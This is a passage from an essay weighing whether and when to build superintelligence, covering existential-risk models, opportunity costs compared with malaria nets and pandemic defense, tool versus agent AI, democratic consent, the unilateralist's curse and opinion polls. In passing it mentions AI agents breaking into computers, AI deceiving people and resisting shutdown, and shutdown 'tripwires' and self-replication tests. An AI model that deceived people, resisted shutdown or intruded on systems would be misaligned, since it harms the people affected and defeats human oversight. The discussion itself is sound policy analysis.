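In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimizes existential risk is usually above zero and may be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers, used this conclusion to argue against pausing technology and claimed that risk "is outrun." But according to a passage it quotes from the paper, permanent stagnation can reduce the risk of dangerous experiments, and faster growth can increase it. A government could accept the paper's conclusion, encourage growth elsewhere in the economy, and still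 delay one especially dangerous system. The harm from the delay would depend on how much growth only that system could provide.

Even when progress improves people's lives, bringing it forward may not help future generations. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord argues that whether it helps depends on what ends humanity. Suppose the quality of life is 1 this year and rises by 1 each year until humanity ends after ten years, for a total of 55. Moving progress forward by a year means skipping the year at 1. If an asteroid ends humanity on a fixed date, people gain a year at 11 and the total rises to 65. If an invention ends humanity, it also arrives a year early, and the total falls to 54. Ord doesn't say which kind of ending is more likely. But if superintelligence might be the fatal invention, supporters of haste can't assume that later generations would benefit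 from getting it sooner.

### Objections to counting future people

Many people think that someone who never exists loses nothing. On this view, neither a delay in settling the galaxies nor human extinction deprives possible people of anything. This removes the impersonal arguments for both haste and delay and leaves only the interests of people now alive, which often favor an earlier launch.

On the strict version of this view, it is hard to explain why a policy that leaves people in the distant future badly off is wrong. Bostrom points out that almost anything that affects the distant future also changes which people are born, because it changes which sperm fertilize which eggs. Suppose people today ruin the world's farmland and leave their descendants hungry in 2300. Different farming policies would have led to different people being born, so none of the hungry people would have been better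 off under them. Most people would still think the policy was wrong. A more moderate view could give weight to the well-being of whoever will exist, without implying that anyone has a duty to make sure that people exist. On that view the farming policy would be wrong, but extinction still wouldn't count as a loss to people who were never born.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of the cases he considers, even if future generations count for nothing. He bases this on an estimate that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per person.

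Others distrust any argument that multiplies a tiny probability by a huge number. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to bring back a fortune tomorrow. However little you believe him, he can promise a fortune large enough to make the trade look worthwhile on average. Bostrom's exchange rate has a similar problem, because it would justify a year's delay to reduce risk by one in a billion, an amount nobody could measure.

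This is a good reason not to rely on the figure of 10 million years, but it hardly affects Binder's rule. The rule doesn't depend on the size of the future, so the best delay is 46 years whether success would bring a thousand more generations or a trillion. The probabilities needn't be tiny either. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) uses comparisons with other cases to estimate the chance that AGI would take control of the resources people now control at 5% to 60%, with a lower chance of extinction. Freitas Groff acknowledges that the exercise is rough, but even 5% is far higher than the probabilities in Pascal's mugging. The objection is stronger against a donor who hopes to reduce the risk by one in a billion than against a government deciding whether to allow a launch.

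The philosopher David Thorstad questions whether the future is likely to be long. In *High risk, low reward*, he argues that high existential risk makes it less valuable to prevent any one catastrophe, because another will probably follow. Suppose humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction every century, forever. It would then survive four more centuries on average. Removing all the risk in this century would raise the average to five, which is well worth doing but adds far less than millions of years.

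Preventing a catastrophe has astronomical value only if the risk soon falls very low and stays there, and Thorstad finds little support for expecting that. According to a summary of his paper, he considers Aschenbrenner's 2020 model the best argument for such a fall, but objects that it treats consumption as the source of the danger when technology is more plausible. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 version, technology can increase the danger, but the risk can still fall if governments respond well enough. They acknowledge that bad policy could reverse this result.

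An aligned superintelligence might not lower the background risk. People would then have less reason to hurry, since a successful launch would improve their lives without making humanity safer. Binder's rule can be extended to this case by also counting the value of life before the launch. If the background risk stayed at 0.1% a year forever and superintelligence made life twice as good, the best delay would rise from 46 years to about 60. If superintelligence instead made life vastly better, the best delay would still be about 46 years.

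## What else could the same money and talent achieve?

People who want to hurry and people who want to wait mostly disagree about when to build superintelligence. Building it at any time takes money, electricity and skilled people that other projects could use. The opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative use of those resources. Even a safe and useful project can fail the test of proportionate costs if something else would do much more good with the same resources.

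### The size of the effort

Four companies are paying for much of the construction. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) lists their capital spending plans for 2026: about $220 billion at Amazon, $195 billion to $205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135 billion to $145 billion at Meta. The total is $720 billion to $740 billion, or about $2 billion a day. That is about triple the 2024 figure, and most of it is for AI, according to *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (International Business Times). By comparison, analysts expected 21 other large American companies, including the biggest automakers and railroads, Exxon Mobil and Walmart, to invest a combined $180 billion in 2026, according to *AI race sends Big Tech's capital spending to stratospheric high* (Day and Bang, 2026).

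A large part of the money goes to Nvidia, which designs the most widely used AI chips. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October, about twice as much as a year earlier. Adding this to the four companies' spending would count many of the same dollars twice, since those companies are among Nvidia's biggest customers. According to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), Nvidia made a profit of $65.3 billion that quarter. Its shareholders can still spend that money on something else, so it isn't a cost to society, unlike the electricity that data centers have used and the time that engineers have spent.

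The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centers of all kinds had used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total, and would use about 945 by 2030. At a steady growth rate, they would use about 550 in 2026, somewhat more than Germany does. The leading AI companies employ only a few thousand researchers, but people with their skills are scarce. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. That leaves fewer people to teach, or to study questions no company would pay for.

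Only part of this effort goes toward superintelligence. Amazon's data centers also run other companies' websites, and Meta uses AI to choose which advertisements people see. The prospectus Anthropic published before selling shares to the public gives a better idea of how one AI company divides its computing. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. It spent $2.4 billion of that on serving paying customers and at most an estimated $640 million on free users. That leaves at least $5.9 billion, or two-thirds, for training, research and the company's own use of its models.

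Even this two-thirds isn't all spending on superintelligence, because the model a company trains this year is the product it sells next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as saying that recursive self-improvement is the core of the business plan. The coding agents that customers rent also help to build the next model. So nobody can say exactly how much the world spends on pursuing a singularity. A round $100 billion, about a seventh of the four companies' capital spending, is large enough to illustrate what else the money could achieve.

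### A break-even example

GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, looks for the programs that save the most lives per dollar. It estimates that saving a life costs $3,500 to $5,500, depending on the program (GiveWell, 2021, last updated November 2025). A malaria net costs about $6 to deliver, but most people who sleep under one would have survived without it, so preventing one death takes hundreds of nets.

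At $5,000 a life, $100 billion would save 20 million people. About 62 million people die each year, so to save as many lives, the same sum spent on superintelligence would have to bring the end of all death forward by about four months. If the project had a one-in-ten chance of success, it would have to bring that date forward by more than three years. These figures are illustrative, and the price of $5,000 would not hold at that scale.

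GiveWell funds the cheapest opportunities first, so each further life costs more to save. In 2023 it estimated that its average grant for saving lives cost about $5,000 per life saved, but that the last one it made cost about $7,500. According to GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025*, it directed $427 million that year, which the four companies spend in about five hours. More than four million young children die each year in low- and middle-income countries, according to the same report, so health programs for young children couldn't save twenty million lives in a single year, however much was spent on them.

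The next table shows how the result changes as the cost of saving a life rises. The last row uses the roughly $1 million that the British government will typically pay to save a life, according to Our World in Data's *Many of us can save a child's life*.

| Average cost of saving a life | Lives saved by $100 billion | Time to gain if success is certain | Time to gain at a 1-in-10 chance | Time to gain at a 1-in-100 chance |
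|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 20 million | 4 months | 3.2 years | 32 years |
| $7,500 | 13 million | 2.6 months | 2.2 years | 22 years |
| $50,000 | 2 million | 12 days | 4 months | 3.2 years |
| $1 million | 100,000 | 14 hours | 6 days | 2 months |

Whether $100 billion could gain that much time depends on how much others are spending. Suppose that superintelligence will arrive once total spending reaches a fixed amount, and that all of the four companies' $730 billion a year counts toward it. Another $100 billion would then bring it forward by 50 days. If success were certain, that would save 8.5 million lives at about $11,800 each, which is more than it costs to save a life with malaria nets but far less than Britain is willing to pay. If only a quarter of the companies' spending counted, the extra money would gain 200 days, and the cost would fall to about $2,900 a life. If the chance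 of success were one in ten, both costs would be ten times as high.

These prices make superintelligence look like a better investment than it is. More money can't shorten a year-long clinical trial, and a cure that prevented only half of all deaths would have to be brought forward by twice as much time to save as many people. The prices also leave out the risk of catastrophe. If the extra $100 billion raised the chance of human extinction by a quarter of a percentage point, it would cause 20 million expected deaths, as many as the malaria nets could prevent at the original price.

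The comparison also leaves out benefits other than preventing deaths. A superintelligence might relieve pain, end poverty and answer scientific questions. Malaria nets also prevent a great deal of nonfatal illness, but they offer a narrower range of benefits.

Most of the money would not otherwise have gone to malaria nets. Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to its shareholders in a single quarter, about 66 times what GiveWell directed in a year, and few of those shareholders will have given the money to a health charity. If Amazon stopped building data centers, it would probably build warehouses or buy back its own shares. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that the four companies can no longer pay for their expansion out of earnings, and that Google's parent company plans to raise $85 billion by selling new shares. Investors who buy those shares will mostly do so instead of making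 other investments.

The break-even example is therefore a poor reason to condemn investors, who weren't choosing between AI and saving children. It matters much more to governments and donors, who could spend the same money on health. Even without that alternative, governments have little reason to subsidize a race that private companies are funding.

### What a charity evaluator thought of the early cause

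Donors faced this choice long before the companies did, and several asked GiveWell about the Singularity Institute. GiveWell cofounder Holden Karnofsky wrote in *Singularity Summit* (2010) that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject, but he didn't think the institute was a good place to donate.

Some readers replied that even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction would outweigh anything an ordinary charity could do. Karnofsky would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figure, but he had no idea how likely the institute was to succeed, and he compared donating to it with giving in to Pascal's mugging. The philosopher Nick Beckstead answered that a donor needs only a lower limit on the probability. He found it plausible that a lifetime of effective donations could reduce existential risk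 by one in a billion.

Beckstead's one-in-a-billion figure is a weak argument for the institute if only people now alive count. One in a billion of 8 billion people is eight lives, which GiveWell's charities could save for about $40,000. The figure supports work on existential risk only if future generations count for a great deal, or if the donor has less than $40,000 to give in a lifetime.

In 2012 Karnofsky published a much longer critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. By then the institute hoped to make superintelligence safe by developing a theory of "Friendly AI" before anyone built one. Karnofsky imagined that the institute had succeeded and that 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the theory and found no mistake. He still thought that switching the machine on would end in disaster more than nine times out of ten, because complicated plans usually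 fail when nobody can test them along the way. Cryptographers had often proved a system secure and later found that the proof, or the definition of "secure," was wrong.

Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, compares routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it, whereas an agent would choose the route and drive there. He expected advanced AI to work as a tool by default, and thought a very capable tool could help people design safe agents later.

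Karnofsky's complaints about the organization were simpler. It had few impressive endorsements, seldom tested itself against measurable goals, and believed without good evidence that its members were unusually rational. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of its budget for the year. Karnofsky called existential risk a fairly promising cause, but said that the lack of other groups working on it was no reason to support a weak one. He said donors could set their money aside until a better group appeared.

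The institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, accepted much of this. He told Karnofsky that the complaints were either correct, especially those about past management, or wrong but not yet answered in clear writing. Others disputed the idea of tool AI in the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. One commenter pointed out that people might carry out an AI's plan without understanding it, so the plan could do harm even if the AI never acted. Another, who managed computer systems for a living, wrote that he routinely let a program act on its own once its answers proved reliable, because that saved him work.

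Both sides were partly right. The chatbots of the early 2020s were much closer to Karnofsky's tools than to the single-minded agents the institute had imagined, and researchers learned a lot by testing them. But companies then turned the chatbots into agents, for roughly the reason the systems manager gave, and some of those agents have since broken into other people's computers. Karnofsky had allowed for this, writing that if people built agents to gain power over their rivals, the remedy would be security measures to stop them, since people in such a hurry would ignore a theory of safety.

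Karnofsky's own priorities changed a great deal. He later ran Open Philanthropy, a large foundation that became a major funder of AI safety research and gave several million dollars to the institute, by then renamed MIRI. According to Alignment Forum's *Holden Karnofsky*, he left in 2024 to work on the security risks of AI and joined Anthropic the following year. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, still funds malaria nets. Its *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) announced a larger yearly sum for GiveWell's programs than before.

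This history supports spending money on making AI safer much more than it supports hastening a singularity, which Karnofsky never recommended. In practice the two are hard to separate. In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, largely to gain influence over its approach to safety, and OpenAI later led the race to develop advanced AI.

### Narrower AI

The most practical alternative use of the chips and the talent is AI for particular purposes, such as finding drugs, forecasting the weather or teaching children to read. A data center can run these systems but can't be turned into malaria nets, and AI researchers can work on medical software without retraining as doctors.

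AlphaFold shows how much such a system can do. Google DeepMind built it to predict the shape of a protein from its chemical sequence, and it can't write an email or break into a computer. Finding a single protein's shape in a laboratory could take months or years. AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, and two of its developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

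In *Stop Treating "AGI" as the North-Star Goal of AI Research* (2025), Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that AGI is a bad goal for the whole field. People mean different things by it, so their apparent agreement hides disputes about what to build. A goal can win support because it suits investors or the available hardware, regardless of its value to society. Developers who promise a system that can do everything can also put off deciding what it is for and how to test it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to choose specific goals, pursue many of them at once and involve more disciplines and communities in the choice.

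A specific goal makes failure easier to see. A team that aims to halve the time it takes to diagnose tuberculosis can check whether it has succeeded. But the complaint that AGI is too vague a goal is somewhat weaker now that companies sell general systems that anyone can test on thousands of tasks.

Those systems also provide the best reply to advocates of narrower AI. In 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg trained a language model largely on financial documents, and within months researchers found that OpenAI's general model GPT-4 beat it on most of their financial tests. That year Microsoft researchers showed that GPT-4, with carefully written instructions, also outscored Med-PaLM 2, a Google model with extra medical training, on nine sets of medical questions. In 2024 Google DeepMind's specialized mathematics systems reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical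 Olympiad, after people translated the problems into a formal language. A year later, general language models reached gold-medal standard working from the problems in ordinary language.

General systems have this advantage partly because real problems involve more than one subject. A doctor who reads a clinical trial needs statistics and plain English as well as medicine. Specialized systems still do well on data unlike ordinary text, such as protein shapes, and a general agent can use them as tools. A world that built only specialized systems would probably miss some real benefits.

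But GPT-4 was far from superintelligence, and its success shows only that breadth is useful. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, takes this into account in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He thinks the greatest danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. He would let developers build a self-driving car that acts on its own but does only one job, or a chatbot that knows about many subjects but waits for a person to act on its answers. He would prevent them from combining all three properties, partly by limiting computing power.

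His proposal is close to Karnofsky's tool AI and has the same weakness. Developers can often turn a general chatbot into an agent by giving it access to a computer and letting it run, and customers will pay for the result. Tools are therefore unlikely to remain tools unless someone has the authority to enforce limits on them. Narrow systems can be dangerous too, since software that helps design vaccines may also help design viruses.

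Narrower AI would weaken the case for building a superintelligence if it provided enough of the benefit that the rest wasn't worth the extra risk. In Bostrom's model with a 3% discount rate, launching a superintelligence is better than never launching one if the risk is below 44%. If narrower medical AI gave people an average of 200 years, that limit would fall to about 12%. Without discounting, it would fall only from 97% to 86%, because the 1,400 years expected with superintelligence would still be seven times as long as 200.

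### Safety and defenses first

Governments and companies could also spend the money on protection before they build anything more dangerous. In 2002, Bostrom named this idea "differential technological development," which means speeding up protective technologies relative to harmful ones.

Some of the protection has little to do with AI. In 2021 the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a group of former American officials, proposed a program costing about $10 billion a year to end the threat of pandemics. Scientists would prepare vaccines in advance for each family of viruses that infects people, and engineers would develop quick home tests and ways to clean the air in buildings. Over ten years the program would cost about $100 billion, the sum in the break-even example.

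The World Health Organization estimates that the COVID-19 pandemic caused about 14.9 million deaths in 2020 and 2021. If the program prevented one pandemic of that size, it would cost about $6,700 per life saved. If it had only an even chance of preventing one, the expected cost would be about $13,400 per life. Both figures are higher than GiveWell's but still very low. The program would be useful whether or not anyone built a superintelligence. It would also reduce the background risk of extinction, which in Binder's model would allow people to wait longer for safer AI.

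A dollar buys far more AI safety research now than it did in 2011, at least on problems that researchers can measure. In an exchange that GiveWell (2011) published, Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who supported the Singularity Institute, suggested "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AI down if it began to behave unexpectedly. Karnofsky thought that much of the institute's work was premature, like designing Facebook before the internet existed. Researchers now have powerful systems to study, and AI agents can do some of the work cheaply, as they did in Anthropic's experiment.

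Money is less useful for safety problems that researchers can't measure. Progress on these depends on people with good judgment, and a larger budget can't produce many such people in a year. Safety research can also make AI more capable. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI systems on human judgments of the systems' behavior, partly to make them safer. The method later helped turn language models into ChatGPT. Spending more on safety therefore puts safety first only if developers wait for the results before they build the next system.

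## Who may decide to pursue it on everyone's behalf?

The third test of legitimacy is whether a company has the right to risk other people's lives by building superintelligence. It wouldn't gain that right afterward, even if the superintelligence cured every disease.

### The Trinity test

On July 16, 1945, the Manhattan Project exploded the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert. Some of its physicists had worried that the heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and that the reaction might spread throughout the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later recalled thinking it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to "run the chance of drawing the final curtain on mankind" (Inside Science, *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*).

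Calculations persuaded the physicists that the bomb would not ignite the air. Three of them, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller, set out the reasoning in a report in August 1946. Wherever the physics was uncertain, they assumed the most dangerous case, and they still found that hot air would radiate energy away faster than fusion could produce it. But as Häggström points out, they called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. They were still asking for better evidence a year after the bomb was tested, although Häggström writes as if the project had tested it despite their warning.

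Accounts differ on how much risk of igniting the atmosphere the Manhattan Project's leaders accepted. The novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Arthur Compton in 1959, wrote that he would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had been above about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical work, insisted that the disaster was impossible, not just unlikely. A risk of three in a million would have meant about 7,000 expected deaths among the roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, almost none of whom knew that anyone was calculating it.

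The physicists were right that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, and they had excuses that AI companies lack. Their country was at war, and a public debate would have revealed the bomb to the enemy, though Germany, which they had feared most, had surrendered two months before the first test. They also understood nuclear forces well enough to calculate what would happen, which nobody can yet do for a superintelligence. Even so, the physicist Percy Bridgman warned before an underwater test in 1946 that the case for taking even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak to an outsider.

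Häggström finds a similar pattern in OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023. In its technical report, OpenAI judged that the model probably couldn't yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, but called for more research on such risks. The company released it anyway, in peacetime, as a commercial product. GPT-4 caused no catastrophe, but as with Trinity, the people who ran the experiment also decided how much evidence of safety was enough.

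### From a veto to a vote

In medicine, a doctor needs the patient's informed consent. Häggström first considers applying the same rule to AI, so that nobody could put a person's life at risk without that person's consent. He rejects this because, as the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued about large engineering projects, requiring everyone affected to agree gives each person a veto. Even if only one person in a million objected to a project affecting the whole world, any one of 8,000 people could stop it. Under this rule, most of the technology that made people richer and healthier would never have existed. But if a project can go ahead over some people's objections, Hansson thinks it is misleading to call this informed consent, because those people could not opt out.

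Häggström concludes that the right standard for AI is collective consent, given through a democratic procedure. In his reply to Bostrom, he requires consent from "a solid majority of the world's population." He wants elections in which the risks of AI are a central issue and voters know enough to judge them. In 2025 he found that neither condition was met. A year later, AI had become an issue in the American midterm campaigns, but much of the argument was about data centers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). A candidate can win by opposing a data center without saying anything about superintelligence.

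Majority approval doesn't justify imposing just any risk on people who haven't agreed to it. If 60% of the world's people approved a launch, about 3.2 billion would not have approved it. About 2.4 billion people are under 18, and most of them can't vote. Majorities do impose small risks on minorities, for example by allowing airplanes to fly over houses, but a town may not vote to stake the lives of unwilling residents on a lottery, however good the prizes. A launch would therefore still have to pass the test of proportionate risk even if a majority approved it.

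The philosopher John Rawls offered a standard between giving everyone a veto and letting a bare majority decide. As *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) summarizes it, political power is legitimate only if it follows a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse. Officials must be able to justify each decision with reasons everyone can follow, even if not everyone agrees with it. They could hardly meet this standard by saying the machine will be worth it if the case for launching it depended on a company's secret test results.

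Consent also has to be informed, and *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) observes that people can't commit themselves to something they don't understand. Nobody could predict what would follow a singularity, which makes informed consent to one difficult but not impossible. A patient can agree to try an experimental drug with unknown side effects if the doctor admits they are unknown. Voters would likewise need to be told what is unknown about superintelligence and about any disagreement among experts.

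AI companies sometimes offer transparency instead of democratic authorization. Anthropic has published a "constitution" describing the values it wants its models to have. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) argues that this isn't democratic authorization, because the public can read the document but Anthropic decides what is in it. In 2023 the company asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a model, and their version differed substantially from its own. That experiment suggests public input is practical and would change the result. However, it concerned how a chatbot should behave, and people could advise on that without agreeing that anyone should build a superintelligence.

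### Did anyone vote for the printing press?

Critics of this standard reply that no technology has ever met it. A reader of the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether fire, the printing press, automobiles or cellphones had had scientific consensus and public support in advance. None had, and some caused great harm. But people adopted these technologies gradually, could watch what happened elsewhere first, and could pass laws in response. Governments required seat belts after cars had been killing people for decades, but nobody could pass such laws if the first superintelligence killed everyone.

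The claim about history is also too broad. Drug companies need a regulator's permission to sell a medicine, and power companies need a license to start a nuclear reactor. Many countries ban human cloning for reproduction although nobody has shown that it would endanger outsiders. These rules prevent developers from deciding alone, though they don't require a popular vote.

Mass use could also count as approval. More than a billion people use AI, most of them voluntarily, and a company could reasonably say that its customers have chosen its product. Their use is good evidence that they find today's systems helpful, but much weaker evidence that they want the next one, just as buying a car doesn't mean supporting a new highway through one's neighborhood. A person may also use AI because competitors or classmates do, while wishing that nobody had it.

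Surveys show that people distinguish between AI's effects on them and its effects on society. In an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos, 50% of Americans considered AI good for them personally, but 57% considered it bad for society, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. In a survey by YouGov (2026) that spring, 26% of Americans had never used AI tools. They would face the same danger from a superintelligence as its heaviest users.

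A stronger reply is that elected governments could have stopped the companies and have mostly chosen not to. President Trump, who won an election, has called warnings about AI a "hoax" and opposes slowing its development. His government has more authority to permit a dangerous industry than the industry itself does, and voters can replace the government. But superintelligence was barely an issue in the 2024 campaign, and 67% of Americans now disapprove of how Trump handles AI, according to the Los Angeles Times. People outside the United States had no vote in that election.

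The hardest objection to requiring consent for a launch starts from Bostrom's point that delay also leads to deaths. The people a superintelligence might have saved never agreed to wait for it, so if launching one requires consent, delaying it seems to require consent too.

The duty not to endanger people is usually stronger than the duty to rescue them. A doctor can't take a healthy person's kidney by force, even if another patient will die without it. Similarly, a company that launches a dangerous system risks killing people who would otherwise have lived, whereas nobody causes the deaths from old age that occur during a delay. This argument is a weaker defense of a legal ban, because a government that forbids a treatment interferes with the dying. But the usual argument for letting patients try a dangerous drug is that it endangers only them, and a dangerous system would endanger other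 people too.

People who judge actions purely by their results will reject this distinction, but they should still hesitate to let companies decide. If both launching and waiting would lead to deaths, everyone has a stake in the choice, and individual consent can't settle it, because each option would need the agreement of people who prefer the other. A collective decision would give a say to the old and the sick, who could vote to launch sooner. It would also have to account for the fact that the survivors of a year's unnecessary delay can still launch, while nobody can reverse a launch that goes wrong.

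### The unilateralist's curse

Even if every company were careful and well-meaning, they might still make poor decisions for everyone, because when any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for all of them. In a 2016 paper, Bostrom and the philosophers Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse. They imagined a team of scientists who accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most of the team think publishing the discovery is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon everyone knows.

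Suppose five groups can each launch a superintelligence that is in fact dangerous, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one launches is about 41%. If the groups reconsidered every year, with the same independent chance of error each time, the chance of a launch within five years would be about 93%.

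Requiring several groups to agree makes such a mistake much less likely, but it can also hold back a safe system. In the table, each group is also assumed to have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe system dangerous.

| Rule for the five groups | Chance of launching a dangerous system | Chance of holding back a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one may launch | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |
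| Four must agree | 0.05% | 8% |
| All must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

The rule in the last row has the same weakness as giving everyone a veto, because the most pessimistic member decides. Requiring a majority makes both an unnecessary delay and a disastrous launch unlikely. But people can correct a delay more easily than a disaster, which is a good argument for requiring four groups to agree instead of three.

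These results depend on the groups making independent mistakes. But real AI companies hire from the same universities, read the same papers and use similar safety tests. If all five always made the same mistakes, the chance of a dangerous launch would be 10% under every rule in the table, and only a judge with different evidence or methods could lower it. Commercial pressure could raise the risk further by biasing all of them toward launching.

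Physicists faced the curse before they built the atomic bomb. In early 1939 Leo Szilard urged colleagues in several countries to keep their work on nuclear chain reactions secret. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris declined, and in April it published evidence that splitting a uranium nucleus releases enough neutrons to make a chain reaction plausible. Within days German physicists wrote to their government about the possibilities. Joliot-Curie did not want to help the Nazis, and he later joined the French Resistance.

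Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position share their evidence, and then act only if the group as a whole would approve. If the leading AI companies followed this advice among themselves, they would reduce the risk of a rash launch. They still wouldn't have the public's consent, because five companies that all want to build superintelligence would poorly represent the people who would have to live with it.

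### What the public thinks

The most widely cited poll on superintelligence comes from Aguirre's campaign group, the Future of Life Institute. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that the polling firm surveyed 2,000 American adults between September 29 and October 5, 2025. The survey defined "superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance on virtually all mental tasks, and it described possible benefits and risks. Of the respondents, 64% opposed developing it under current conditions. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, that figure includes 30% who thought nobody should ever develop it and 34% who would wait for confirmation that people could control it and make it safe.

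Only 5% of respondents wanted superhuman AI "as quickly as possible." Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) describes this as 5% support for the status quo of fast, unregulated development. But Bryson Gillette counted 16% as favoring continued development. The other 11% or so would have left it to normal business processes, which is arguably also the status quo. When the institute's president, Max Tegmark, announced that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, he included this group and everyone who was unsure. A fairer summary is that opponents of going ahead under current conditions outnumbered supporters four to one.

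Pollsters with no campaign to promote have also found widespread unease. The table also includes Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), the YouGov survey, and the poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC reported in the Los Angeles Times.

| Poll | Sample and date | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, for the Future of Life Institute | 2,000 US adults, September–October 2025 | How should companies develop superhuman AI? | 64% never, or only once safe; 16% normally or as fast as possible |
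| Pew Research Center | 5,119 US adults, February 2026 | How fast is AI advancing? | 63% too quickly; 19% about right; 2% too slowly; 16% not sure |
| YouGov | 1,099 US adult citizens, March–April 2026 | How concerned are you that AI will end the human race? | 45% very or somewhat; 38% not very or not at all; 18% not sure |
| AP-NORC, in the Los Angeles Times | US adults, published October 2026 | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast; 27% about right; 8% too slow |

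The two 64% figures measure different things, since a person can want AI to slow down without wanting to postpone superintelligence until it is safe. Concern about extinction seems to be growing. YouGov put it at 37% in March 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute, and at 45% a year later.

Other answers are harder to reconcile. In September 2026, CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 American adults. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reports that most worried that AI would harm people on its own and wanted to slow it down, but very few wanted to stop it completely. Most also wanted the United States to develop AI faster than China. A government could use that poll to justify either pausing AI development or speeding it up.

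There is less evidence from outside the United States. In a YouGov poll for ControlAI, a British group that campaigns against superintelligence, 60% of Britons wanted to ban smarter-than-human AI and 87% wanted a law requiring developers to prove their systems are safe before release, according to BGR. Mandate, a polling company, asked nearly 14,000 people in nine countries about AI in general. According to Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets*, 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons thought AI already harmed society, compared with 35% in continental Europe. In Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary, between 41% and 45% of respondents were neutral or didn't know. None of these surveys covered China or India, where more than a third of humanity lives.

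The companies can't claim that Americans have given even informal consent to superintelligence when polls like these show that most want to wait or refuse. But answering a poll isn't the same as giving or withholding consent. A respondent may have thought about the question for only a minute, doesn't have to give anything up, and knows that the answer will have no effect. Opinion can also change quickly after an accident or a cure.

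It isn't clear what better-informed people would say. In Bryson Gillette's poll, opposition to superhuman AI under current conditions rose from 49% among people who knew little about AI's abilities to 72% among those who knew most. But the poll's knowledge test gave points for knowing that AI can already deceive people and resist being shut down, so a high score partly reflected having heard about AI's dangers. Support for unrestricted development was unusually high among people who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert (46%) and among people who work on AI (52%).

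When asked who should decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI, respondents most often chose international scientific organizations, government regulators and independent scientific organizations. Technology companies came fourth. A democratic public may reasonably want experts to judge whether a system is safe, but experts have no special authority to decide how much risk everyone else should take.

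### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until two conditions are met. Scientists must broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and there must be "strong public buy-in." These conditions roughly match the tests of proportionate risk and standing, respectively. Because the statement requires both, a company could not proceed on proof of safety or public support alone.

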